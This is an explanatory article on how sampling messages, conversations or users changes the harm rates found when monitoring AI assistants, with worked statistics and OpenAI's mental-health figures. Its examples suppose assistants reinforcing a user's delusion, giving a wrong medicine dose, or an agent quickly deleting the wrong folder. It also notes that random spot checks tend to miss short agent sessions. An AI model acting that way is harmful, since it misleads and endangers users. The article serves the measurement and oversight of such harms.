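# How the unit of sampling changes what monitoring of AI assistants finds

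## Messages, conversations and users as units of sampling

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, monitor their use by inspecting a sample of the traffic. The unit of sampling is what they draw at random, which can be a message, a conversation, or a user together with everything that user wrote in some period. Heavy users send far more messages than average, so they account for most of a sample of messages but very little of a sample of users. A harm that falls mainly on heavy users therefore looks common among sampled messages and rare among sampled users. The reverse is true of a harm that affects many light users once each.

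### Why providers sample, and how a check runs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that tests before release mostly run in controlled settings and that a model can behave differently on the same input from one time to the next. Providers therefore look at real use as well, but they cannot read all of it. OpenAI's Adam Fry put the company's active users at 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Anthropic built a system called Clio, in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that staff need not read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives volume as one reason for building it. The other reasons are that users confide private and business matters to an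 assistant, and that reading conversations all day is repetitive and sometimes distressing.

The resources needed for labelling depend heavily on whether a model or a person does it. A Clio run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. A person who needed five minutes per conversation would spend more than 8,000 hours labelling them. Cheap models could label nearly everything, but stronger models cost more, and someone still has to compare the labels with human judgement on a smaller set. Rao and colleagues consider the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring an open question.

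Privacy also limits what a provider looks at. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a way to detect risk factors for psychological harm in conversations with AI. Its detectors label only the AI's responses, never the user's words, and the paper suggests validating them on synthetic and outside data so that nobody routinely reads live conversations. For Signals, its public statistics on what people use ChatGPT for, OpenAI uses software that strips identifying details from each message and cuts its link to the user's account before a classifier sees it, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. This protects people, but it also prevents anyone from grouping the labelled messages by user to calculate rates per user.

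To run the check, the provider draws units at random, a classifier or a human reviewer labels them, and the provider reports a prevalence, the share of units that show a given harm or sign of risk. For example, to test how well its safety classifiers worked, Anthropic drew 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024. A model gave each a "concern" score from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the scores with what the classifiers had flagged.

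### What counts as one unit

A message is a single turn by the user or the assistant, and message counts differ in whose turns they include. Signals classifies what users send, while a monitor looking for bad advice would count the assistant's replies.

A conversation is one thread of messages between a user and an assistant. The user decides where it ends, so it is not a consistent unit. Some people open a new thread for every question, and others keep one thread going indefinitely and switch topics within it. For coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, a conversation is usually called a session. Sessions also contain two smaller units, turns and tool calls. A turn is one stretch of work by the model between two human inputs, and a tool call is one action the agent takes through software, such as editing a file or sending an email. A monitor can also sample moments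 in time and inspect whatever is running at each one.

In practice, a user is an account, though one person may hold several accounts and several people may share one. The difference between people and accounts matters most when abuse is deliberate. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the analysts could see the abuse only by looking at many accounts together.

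### The units sampled, labelled and reported

A published rate involves three units, which need not match. The unit of sampling is what the provider draws, the labelled unit is what the classifier or reviewer judges, and the unit of reporting is what is counted in the denominator of the published percentage.

OpenAI's Signals uses the message as the unit of both sampling and reporting. The current release, *Signals individual data* (2026), is based on a sample of messages sent from individual plans up to September 2026. According to the README for the first release, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month, used a classifier to label the last user message, and reported shares of messages. The classifier used up to ten earlier messages only as context, because a message such as "make it shorter" means little alone.

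OpenAI's earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), also reported shares of messages, but it sampled conversations first and then one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the switch to sampling messages directly caused "some variations in reported shares". One of Clio's two sampling methods has a different mismatch. It samples individual model outputs, keeps one per conversation, and passes on the transcript up to that output. The labels apply to conversations, but long conversations are more likely to be included than short ones because they contain more outputs.

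The wording does not always make clear which of these designs was used. The README describes the monthly Signals sample as 100,000 messages. OpenAI's methodology page for the same period describes it as 100,000 "conversations", but the next sentence explains that messages are sampled uniformly.

Some questions require a sample of users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed 0.1% of the accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A sample of messages that weren't linked to accounts could not have shown this. The increase also affects every message sample, because the same person accounts for more of the messages as the months pass.

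Privacy guarantees also depend on the unit. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to published figures that the presence or absence of one unit barely changes the result. OpenAI uses the message as that unit, while *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of AI image generation, uses the conversation. A per-message guarantee protects someone who wrote 200 messages much less than someone who wrote four, and protecting the whole person equally well would take far more noise.

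### An invented platform with two harms

A made-up example shows how much the rates can differ. A platform with 100 users is observed for one week, and only the assistant's replies count as messages. Ninety light users each hold one conversation of 4 messages. Ten heavy users each hold 10 conversations of 20 messages.

Two harms occur that week. Harm A, which might be an assistant repeatedly reinforcing a delusion, affects 2 of the heavy users and appears in half the messages of every conversation they have. Harm B is a single bad message to each of 9 light users, such as a wrong dose for a common medicine.

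| | Users | Conversations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | 100 | 190 | 2,360 |
| Heavy users' part | 10 (10%) | 100 (53%) | 2,000 (85%) |
| Harm A | 2 (2%) | 20 (10.5%) | 200 (8.5%) |
| Harm B | 9 (9%) | 9 (4.7%) | 9 (0.4%) |

Counted by user, harm B is four and a half times as common as harm A. Counted by message, harm A is 22 times as common as harm B. A reviewer who draws 100 messages should expect to meet harm A eight or nine times and will more likely than not miss harm B altogether. A reviewer who draws 50 users and reads everything they received should expect one case of A and four or five of B. Each of them would come away with a different idea of the platform's main problem, and neither would have made a mistake. (The cause is that a message draw reaches each user in proportion to how much that user writes. OpenAI's mental-health figures, which the company counted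 by user and by message, show the two rates parting in real data.)

All six percentages are correct, but they measure different things. If the provider wants to know how many people it may have to warn, it needs the user counts, which are 2 for harm A and 9 for harm B. If it wants to know how much of the assistant's output is bad, it needs the message counts, which are 200 for harm A and 9 for harm B. The conversation rate measures how often a conversation goes wrong at some point, which is useful to a team that reviews conversations one at a time.

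Of the three rates, the conversation rate is the most fragile, because it depends on how users divide their messages into threads, a habit unrelated to harm. Suppose the ten heavy users had exchanged the same messages with the assistant but each kept them in one long thread. The platform would then have 100 conversations instead of 190. Harm A would fall from 10.5% of conversations to 2%, and harm B would rise from 4.7% to 9%, making B the more common of the two by conversation.

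### Two rates per user, and the time window

The 2% and 9% in the users column follow the any-message rule, under which any user or conversation with at least one positive message counts as positive. A user who received 100 harmful messages therefore counts the same as a user who received one.

Another user-level figure partly accounts for how many harmful messages each user received. It is the fraction of each user's received messages that were harmful, averaged over all users, with people who received no harmful messages counted as zero. On the invented platform, half of the messages each of the 2 heavy users received were harmful, so the figure for harm A is 2 × 0.5 / 100, or 1%. For harm B, a quarter of the messages each of 9 light users received were harmful, so the figure is 9 × 0.25 / 100, or 2.25%. Harm B's figure is still higher, but by a factor of 2.25 rather than the 4.5 under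 the any-message rule.

Both figures could be reported as "the rate per user", but they require very different amounts of labelling. To estimate the average fraction, a monitor can sample users and label one random message from each. To estimate the any-message figure, the monitor has to label every message each sampled user received, which averages about 24 per person on this platform and reaches 200 for a heavy user. A monitor who checked only one message per user would catch each case of harm B only a quarter of the time.

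The any-message rule can also turn a classifier's low error rate per message into a high error rate per user. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, with each mistake independent of the others. It will wrongly mark about 4% of light users, who send four messages each, and about 87% of heavy users, who send 200. On a platform with no harm at all, it would mark about 12 users in 100, more than either harm A or harm B affects.

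Counting conversations instead of responses can change the reported rate considerably. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study in which an extension audited the chatbot responses that 45 participants received, the auditing model flagged 43.2% of responses in the first week, while 64.4% of that week's conversations had at least one detected issue. A news report could present either figure as the share of chatbot use that raised a concern.

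The length of the measurement window affects the two user-level figures differently. Suppose the same 100 people use the invented platform every week, and harm B affects 9 light users picked at random each week. The share of users who have ever met harm B is 9% after one week, about 31% after four weeks and about 90% after a year. The assistant has not become any worse, since harm B still makes up 0.4% of messages and the average harmful fraction stays at about 2.25%. If harm A stays with the same two people, it affects 2% of users whether the window is a week or a year. The any-message share therefore grows with the window to the extent that a harm reaches new people, so a weekly figure for one harm is not comparable with an annual figure for another.

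For a fixed group of users, that share can only rise or stay the same. In real groups, users come and go, so the denominator grows too. If the 90 light users were different people each week, the four-week total would be 370 users. Harm B would have reached 36 of them, or 9.7%, and harm A would have dropped to 0.5%. The result therefore depends on how an active user is defined. OpenAI counts a user as weekly active if they sent a message in the past seven days, and uses 28-day windows to measure how much people write. Someone who uses ChatGPT once every two weeks is counted in about half of all seven-day windows and in every 28-day window.

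A conversation can also span two time periods and be counted in both. In *Safety Nudges*, 520 conversations were active in the first week and 591 in the second, but the total was 1,075 because 36 were active in both weeks.

A rate can be interpreted only if the question behind it specifies the population, the unit and the time window in advance. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a worked example that specifies all three: among conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many per calendar year does the AI system encourage such thoughts or fail to discourage them? Because the unit is the conversation, a person who returns in fifty separate threads can count fifty times, while a person who sends thousands of messages in a single thread counts once.

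## Length-biased sampling and the inspection paradox

In spring 1974 the State University of New York at Stony Brook taught 737 classes with an average of 40.5 students each, but the average student sat in a class of 147, as Feld and Grofman calculated in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences* (1977). The two averages differ because the registrar counts each class once, while a survey of students counts a lecture of 300 people 300 times and a seminar of five people five times. The gap was much wider in the music department, where 30 courses had 55 students on average but the average music student's class had 659.

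Downey, in *Relay Races and Revolving Doors*, found the same pattern at Purdue University in 2013–14, where the average class had about 35 students and the average student's class had over 90. (Purdue published class sizes only in bands, so Downey had to guess how far above 100 the largest ones went.)

Sampling messages at random over-represents heavy users, just as surveying students about their classes over-represents large classes. Statisticians call this length-biased or size-biased sampling, where a group's chance of being sampled rises in proportion to its size or duration. As a result, the group containing a randomly drawn item is larger on average than a randomly drawn group, which is known as the inspection paradox.

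### The bus stop

The best-known version involves time and comes from William Feller's probability textbook. *Size Bias for One and All* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2018), a survey of the subject, opens with it. Suppose buses arrive at random, 10 minutes apart on average, and the time since the last bus doesn't help predict the next. How long should someone who turns up at an arbitrary moment expect to wait? One argument gives 10 minutes, because the next bus is always 10 minutes away on average, however long ago the last one came. Another gives 5, because the average gap is 10 minutes and people arrive halfway through a gap on average.

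The answer is 10 minutes. The argument for 5 fails because the passenger picks a moment, not a gap, and long gaps contain more moments. Arratia and Goldstein (2018), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, compare the passenger to a dart thrown from far away at a line cut into pieces. The dart is twice as likely to hit a piece that is twice as long. For these buses, the gap the passenger lands in averages 20 minutes, so the average wait is half of that, or 10 minutes.

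The size of the effect depends on how uneven the gaps are. If buses came exactly every 10 minutes, the wait would average 5. Downey timed 70 gaps between trains on Boston's Red Line, which ran fairly regularly, and the average was 7.8 minutes. Weighting each gap by its length gives 8.7 minutes, so passengers met gaps only about 12% longer than the operator's average. (Downey's own figure of 9.2 minutes comes from a random resample of the gaps, which changes from run to run.)

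Survey statisticians were using size bias deliberately by 1943, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out how to sample groups with probability proportional to size. In 1969 David Cox pointed out an accidental case in the textile industry. Testers estimated average fibre length by gripping some fibres in a pincer and measuring them, but the pincer was more likely to miss short ones. In renewal theory, the mathematics of things that wear out and get replaced, the "inspection paradox" is that an inspector who arrives at a random time tends to find a part with a longer life than average.

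### The size-biased distribution

Let N be the number of messages a user receives in a week, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across users, and let p(n) be the share of users who receive exactly n. Those users account for n × p(n) messages per user on the platform, out of μ in total. The chance that a random message belongs to a user with n messages is therefore

p*(n) = n × p(n) / μ

This is the size-biased distribution. To find its mean, multiply each n by p*(n) and add up, which gives E[N²]/μ, where E stands for the average over users. Since E[N²] equals μ² + σ², the mean is

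μ + σ²/μ

On the invented platform of 90 light and 10 heavy users, μ is 23.6 messages and σ is 58.8. The second term is 3,457/23.6, or 146.5, so a random message belongs to a user who receives 170 messages on average, about seven times the mean across users. No user receives 23.6 or 170 messages, since everyone receives 4 or 200, but the gap between the two averages measures how far a message sample is skewed towards heavy users.

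Because the formula includes σ, the size-biased mean can rise while the ordinary mean falls. *Length-Biased Sampling* (Wrigley-Field, 2017) gives an example from American families. Parents had the fewest children during the Great Depression and the most during the postwar baby boom, yet children born in the Depression came from larger families, on average, than baby-boom children. Depression families were either very small or very large, and the large ones had most of the children. An AI provider could see something similar if many people tried its assistant once while a few came to use it all day. The average user would send fewer messages, but the average message would come from a heavier user than before.

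Groups of size zero never appear in the sample. A survey of children misses childless couples, and a sample of this week's messages misses everyone who sent none, including anyone who stopped using the assistant because of what it told them last week.

### Why the message rate and the user average differ

Size bias distorts a harm rate only when harm varies with use. If heavy and light users received harmful messages at the same rate, it would not matter which group supplied the sample. The size of the distortion depends on how harm and use vary together, and a short identity gives it exactly.

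Let h be the fraction of a user's messages that are harmful. The average over users is E[h]. The message rate is the number of harmful messages divided by the number of all messages, or E[Nh]/E[N]. By definition, the covariance of N and h is Cov(N, h) = E[Nh] − E[N]E[h]. It is positive when users with more messages tend to have a higher harmful fraction and negative when they tend to have a lower one. Substituting for E[Nh] gives

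message rate = E[h] + Cov(N, h)/E[N]

Message sampling therefore gives a higher figure than the user average when the share of harmful messages rises with use, and a lower figure when it falls with use. On the invented platform, harm A is an example of the first case, making up half the messages of 2 heavy users. Harm B is an example of the second, making up one message out of four for each of 9 light users.

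| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| User average, E[h] | 1% | 2.25% |
| Harmful messages per user, E[Nh] | 2 | 0.09 |
| Cov(N, h) | 2 − 23.6 × 0.01 = 1.764 | 0.09 − 23.6 × 0.0225 = −0.441 |
| Cov(N, h)/E[N] | +7.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Message rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |

Even a weak correlation between N and h can produce these shifts. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the gap between the two rates equals the correlation times the standard deviation of h times σ/μ. On this platform, use is so uneven that σ/μ is about 2.5. The correlation is 0.43 for harm A and only −0.10 for harm B. An analyst would probably dismiss the correlation for harm B as negligible, yet it cuts the reported rate to about a sixth. When a few users account for more of the traffic, a weaker correlation is enough to separate the two rates.

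Feld and Grofman's university is a real example of negative covariance. Average attendance across classes was 62%, but only 52% of registered students were attending, because students skipped large classes more often than small ones. The 10-point difference is the covariance term.

The identity applies to the average harmful fraction, not the any-message share (2% for harm A and 9% for harm B). The any-message share is always at least as large as the average fraction, so a message rate can be above the average fraction but below the any-message share.

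Medical statisticians call this informative cluster size. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* lists dental health as one application. Someone who has lost most of their teeth contributes few teeth to a study, so an average over teeth gives the least weight to the people with the worst dental health. The standard correction, described in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, weights each tooth by one over the number of teeth that person has.

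The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for trials that randomise whole groups such as clinics, treats the average over individuals and the average over groups as answers to different questions. Investigators have to decide whether they want to know about the typical patient or the typical clinic. An AI provider has to make a similar choice between averaging over messages and averaging over users.

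### Spot checks and cancer screening

A monitor that checks whatever is running at a random moment is more likely to catch long tasks than short ones, just as the bus passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses. Doctors have studied the consequences of this bias for decades, because a screening test also checks for disease at a single moment.

A breast tumour spends some time large enough to show on a mammogram but too small to cause symptoms. Berry (2008), in *The screening mammography paradox*, calls this period the sojourn time and explains that screening finds tumours in proportion to its length. Aggressive tumours pass through the period quickly, so they tend to surface between screenings, when the woman notices symptoms. Slow-growing tumours can stay in it for years, which gives screening more chances to find them. A survey of European registries, *Use of population-based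 cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, reports that tumours found by screening were smaller and at an earlier stage, while those found between screenings more often had aggressive features. This is the pattern that length bias would produce.

Suppose slow tumours are detectable for four years and fast ones for six months, and both arise equally often. A single round of perfect screening would then find eight slow tumours for every fast one. The patients it found would also live longer than other patients, even if early detection did not help them. Berry describes overdiagnosis as the extreme case, in which a tumour grows so slowly that it would never have killed the woman and is found only through screening.

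Live monitoring of AI agents has the same weakness. If 8-hour and 30-second sessions start equally often, a check at a random moment is 960 times as likely to land in a long session as in a short one. It is therefore likely to miss an agent that deletes the wrong folder within seconds and stops, just as screening tends to miss a fast tumour. Unlike the tumour, which eventually produces symptoms that send the patient to a doctor, the agent's mistake comes to light only if someone notices and reports it.

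Watching for longer reduces the bias. Downey estimates that about 45% of US federal prison sentences are under a year, but that fewer than 5% of the prisoners present on a given day are serving one that short. Among the prisoners someone would meet during a 13-month stay, the share would be about 15%. The chance that a visit of length y overlaps a stay of length x is proportional to x + y, so a longer visit raises the chance proportionally more for short stays than for long ones. A monitor that watched all sessions for an hour would be only about nine times as likely to catch the 8-hour session as the 30-second one.

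A provider that keeps logs can avoid the problem by sampling from a list of finished sessions, where each session appears once whatever its length. But this method finds harm only after the session has ended. To stop an agent while it is doing harm, a provider has to watch sessions as they run.

### Inclusion probability and the sampling rate

Exact proportionality to size holds for a single draw. A provider usually draws many messages, and it may then want to know which users are represented. Suppose each message enters the sample with probability r, independently of the others. A user with n messages stays out only if all n messages do, so the inclusion probability, the chance that the user appears at least once, is

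1 − (1 − r)^n

When r is tiny, this is close to r × n, which is ordinary length bias. As r increases, heavy users' chances level off near 1 while light users' chances keep rising. On the invented platform, the bias towards heavy users fades as follows.

| Messages sampled | Chance a light user appears | Chance a heavy user appears | Heavy users among those who appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 18% | 83% |
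| 1% | 3.9% | 87% | 71% |
| 10% | 34% | nearly 100% | 24% |
| 50% | 94% | nearly 100% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Repeated cancer screening relies on a similar effect. In the example above, a mammogram every two years would find every slow tumour and a quarter of the fast ones, and one every six months would find them all. According to *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology*, theory predicts that length bias is greatest at the first screening round and may almost vanish by the third if the rounds are close together. The bias seemed to persist in that study's patients, possibly because most of the later cancers were found in the second round, or because the gap between rounds was too long to catch the fastest tumours.

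A larger sample of messages reduces the bias in a list of users that counts each user once, but it does not move the message rate towards the user average. Harm A is 8.5% of messages whether the provider reads one message in a thousand or all of them. Reading more messages only makes the estimate of that rate more precise.

A sample can also include a user without including the harm. At a 10% sampling rate, a light user has a 34% chance of appearing in the sample, but the one bad message in harm B has only a 10% chance. The provider has a 34% chance of finding that message only if it reads everything else the sampled user received.

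### Inverse weighting

If the provider knows each unit's probability of being sampled, it can correct the bias by weighting each sampled unit in proportion to one over that probability. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. If the provider selects a user by drawing a single message at random, that user's weight is one over their number of messages.

In records from 17 US states, 51% of prison admissions were of people admitted once, 25% were of people admitted twice, 13% were of people admitted three times, and so on. Repeat offenders therefore accounted for 49% of admissions, but that figure counts a person with three admissions three times. To find their share of people, Downey divided each percentage by the number of admissions per person, which turns 51, 25 and 13 into 51, 12.5 and 4.3, and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. Repeat offenders then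 made up 28% of the people. Applied to messages on the invented platform, the same method reduces the heavy users' share from 85% to the correct 10%.

Pinterest has used the method daily for over a year to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Violations are rare, so the system draws more of the items that attract many views and that a safety model rates as risky. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. The safety model can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, because its scores affect only which items are drawn. Pinterest also gives every item a nonzero chance of being drawn, because weighting can't account for items that could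 never be in the sample.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Suppose a platform with the same make-up as the invented one, but millions of users, draws 1,000 messages and weights them to estimate the user average. About 153 of the messages will come from light users, and each of those counts 50 times as much as a heavy user's message. If the classifier wrongly flags one light user's message, the estimated rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. The same mistake on a heavy user's message adds about 0.01 points. Dobi and colleagues track this loss of precision with the survey statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 188, so the 1,000 messages give an estimate about as precise as one from 188 users drawn directly. Downey's test on a biased sample of 500 class sizes also recovered the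 true distribution only approximately, with slightly too few small classes and too many of 50 to 80 students.

Weighting fails more seriously when small units are missing from the sample. On the original platform of 100 users, a 0.1% message sample contains no light users about 70% of the time, and weighting cannot make up for messages that were never sampled. In the remaining samples, one or two light users get very large weights and the estimate jumps. The method is correct on average over many such samples, but a provider has only one, and the estimate from that sample can be far off.

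Network engineers have the same difficulty with internet traffic, which they often monitor by keeping one packet in a thousand. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *XNET*, note that random packet sampling favours large flows such as video streams, while attackers' communications often travel in small flows to addresses that hardly anyone else contacts. Their system keeps only some of the traffic to popular addresses but every packet to and from rarely contacted ones. It cut the traffic to be monitored by up to 84% while making otherwise negligible traffic five times as visible. An AI provider could do the equivalent by sampling light users separately and at a higher rate, a form of stratified sampling.

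Inverse weighting also requires the size of each unit, which a thin sample does not reveal. In *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance*, a 2007 study of packet sampling, more than 90% of the flows in the sampled stream consisted of a single packet, although the original flows varied much more in length. In *On Set Size Distribution Estimation and the Characterization of Large Networks*, Murai, Ribeiro and colleagues (2012) proved that if sizes have a heavy tail and the sampler keeps fewer than half the items, the data contain almost no information about the original sizes, or even their average. Using emails from Enron, they kept a quarter of the links between senders and recipients and tried to estimate how many people had written to each recipient. Raising the number of observed recipients from 5,000 to 100,000 barely improved the estimates.

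This problem affects anyone outside the company who receives a random sample of messages, and any provider that discards each account's message count to protect privacy. A provider that can look up the counts does not have it. A provider that cuts the link between messages and accounts before labelling, as OpenAI does for Signals, can still weight the messages if it first attaches the account's rough message count to each one, though this reduces privacy somewhat.

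### How much a clustered sample is worth

Sampling several messages from the same conversation or user also affects the precision of an estimated rate, because those messages tend to resemble one another. If an assistant has encouraged a delusion in one reply, its next reply is more likely to do so too, so reading that next reply adds less information than reading a reply to somebody else.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies Kish's measure of this loss to texts by the same author. If the sample contains m messages from each conversation, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent messages by a factor called the design effect:

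1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between conversations rather than within them. It is 0 if messages in the same conversation are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all the messages in each conversation have the same label. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 1,000 messages from 50 conversations give an estimate about as precise as 150 independent messages would. If 5% of the messages are harmful, the margin of error is about ±3.5 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 from the formula for independent messages.

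The m in the formula is the number of messages sampled per conversation, not the conversation's full length. A provider that draws 1,000 single messages from millions of conversations will rarely draw two from the same one, so the penalty is almost zero.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *GEMCo* (2026) found values of 0.03 to 0.04 for labels of what people were doing or feeling in counselling conversations. At 20 messages per conversation, 1,000 messages would then carry as much information as about 600 independent ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four chatbots 120 questions, five times each, and recorded whether the answers named an individual professional. The correlation among the 20 answers to each question was much higher, at 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

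Each harm also needs its own effective sample size. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the same 1,000 rows can be equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for one about the 95th percentile. The spread is even wider on the invented platform. In any heavy user's conversation, harm A appears in either half the messages or none, so ρ is a little over 0.4 and the design effect is about 9. Harm B never occurs twice for the same light user, so ρ is slightly negative and reading all four of a light user's messages loses no precision.

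When some users receive far more texts than others, length bias also affects the design effect. Anglin follows Kish in approximating m by the average number of texts per person. But if a monitor reads everything that each sampled user received, and ρ is the same for all users, the correct m is the size-biased average. For the invented platform, the size-biased average is 170 and the plain average is 23.6. With ρ at 0.3, the design effect is about 52, whereas the plain average would give about 8.

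Clustering also makes a sample with no harmful results weaker evidence that harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmless results can rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, provided the trials are roughly independent. If a harm tends to fill whole conversations, 300 harmless messages from 15 conversations would not be roughly independent.

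For a fixed labelling budget, it is therefore usually better to sample more people and label fewer messages from each. In Anglin's example, which has 400 labelled texts and ρ at 0.1, the margin of error on a classifier's 90% score is 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. This advice conflicts with the any-message rule, which requires reading everything a sampled user received.

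## OpenAI's mental-health figures, counted by user and by message

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), a post about changes to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI estimated how often users show signs of serious mental distress. For each kind of distress, it gave one rate as a share of weekly users and another as a share of messages.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | User rate ÷ message rate |
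|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

Signs of suicidal intent and emotional attachment are equally common when counted by user. Suicidal signs are two-thirds more common than signs of attachment when counted by message, though OpenAI defined suicidal signs more broadly for messages than for users. Some users and messages show more than one sign, so the rows overlap.

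OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. It does not seem to have published new estimates since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new rates of distress. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use. The figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed from it in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) are about how long teenagers use ChatGPT. They averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch.

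### From two rates to messages per person

Together, the two rates give a rough idea of how many worrying messages each affected person sends. Dividing the message rate by the user rate and rearranging gives

message rate / user rate = (flagged messages per flagged user) / (messages per average user)

For harm A on the invented platform, the ratio is 100 / 23.6, or 4.2, which matches the 8.5% of messages divided by the 2% of users. A message rate is higher than a user rate only if flagged users have more flagged messages than the average user has messages in total. None of OpenAI's three signs comes close to meeting that condition.

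To convert the ratio into a number of messages, we need to know how many messages the average user sends. According to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, more than 700 million weekly users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. That is about 25 messages per user per week. OpenAI's own study, as quoted by National Review, gives 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or nearly 26 each. The results below use 25.

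| Sign | Flagged messages per flagged user per week | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 3.6 | 1.7 to 5.8 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 8.3 | 7.3 to 9.5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 |

The range is widest for psychosis and mania because a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%.

The calculation also assumes that the average user sent as many messages a week in October as in July. If total messages had stayed at 18 billion a week while users grew to 800 million, the average would be 22.5 messages per user, and all three results would fall by a tenth.

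A larger uncertainty is that OpenAI does not say whether its percentages cover only the messages people sent or also the assistant's replies. The 2.5 billion figure covers only messages people sent. If the percentages include replies, the average user has about 50 messages a week, the results double to roughly 7, 17 and 10, and some of the flagged messages might be the assistant's. OpenAI also does not say whether the figures include business accounts.

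The calculation also assumes that OpenAI counted a user if any one of their messages was flagged, and that the same classifier produced both rates. OpenAI may instead have judged users on a whole conversation or on several messages together. It wrote in 2026 that signs of risk can be "spread across messages", and a user flagged for such a pattern might have no individually flagged message.

Even if all these assumptions hold, 3.6 is only an average. It could mean that most flagged users send three or four such messages, or that most send one and a few send dozens. It also leaves open how much of a person's use the flagged messages make up. Four messages are about a sixth of an average user's week but only 1% of the week of someone who sends 400. (OpenAI's study with MIT found emotional use concentrated among a small group of heavy users.)

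### Two definitions of suicidal risk

The user and message rates in the suicide row use different definitions. The user rate counts people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message rate counts messages with "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent", which is broader because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

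Some of the flagged messages must therefore come from people outside the 0.15%, unless everyone who hints at suicide also speaks of it explicitly in the same week. So 8.3 is too high an estimate of how many explicit messages each flagged user sends. If half of the flagged messages came from people outside the 0.15%, the people inside it would have sent about four each, including some implicit ones.

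OpenAI did not publish the share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts, explicit or implicit, but the two figures set limits on it. The share must be at least 0.15%, because the broader definition includes everyone who meets the narrower one. It can be at most 1.25%, which would happen if every flagged message came from a different person (0.05% of messages × 25 messages per user). With 800 million weekly users, that is between 1.2 million and 10 million people a week.

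### One week and four weeks

OpenAI's user rates are for a single week. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, and 0.07% of them show signs of psychosis or mania each week. The four-week rate would be between 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, and 0.28%, if different people do each week. That is between 560,000 and 2.24 million people.

OpenAI published nothing that narrows this range. Episodes of psychosis or mania often last for weeks, which would keep the four-week figure low. False alarms spread randomly across users would raise it, because they would mostly affect different people each week. Turnover among users would lower both percentages somewhat.

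If the same people show signs each week, the number of flagged messages per flagged person over four weeks is about 14, which would suggest a smaller group with a lasting problem. If new people show signs each week, the number stays at 3.6, which would suggest a larger group whose problems last about a week. The message rate is 0.01% in both cases.

The gap widens over a year. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to all the main chatbots and estimated that Americans had about 12 million conversations in 2025 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The method in effect counts one conversation per flagged user per week, so, as the paper acknowledges, a conversation lasting more than a week may be counted more than once. The number of people could be anywhere from about 360,000, if the same users recurred all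 year, to about 12 million, if none did.

### Numbers of people in the press

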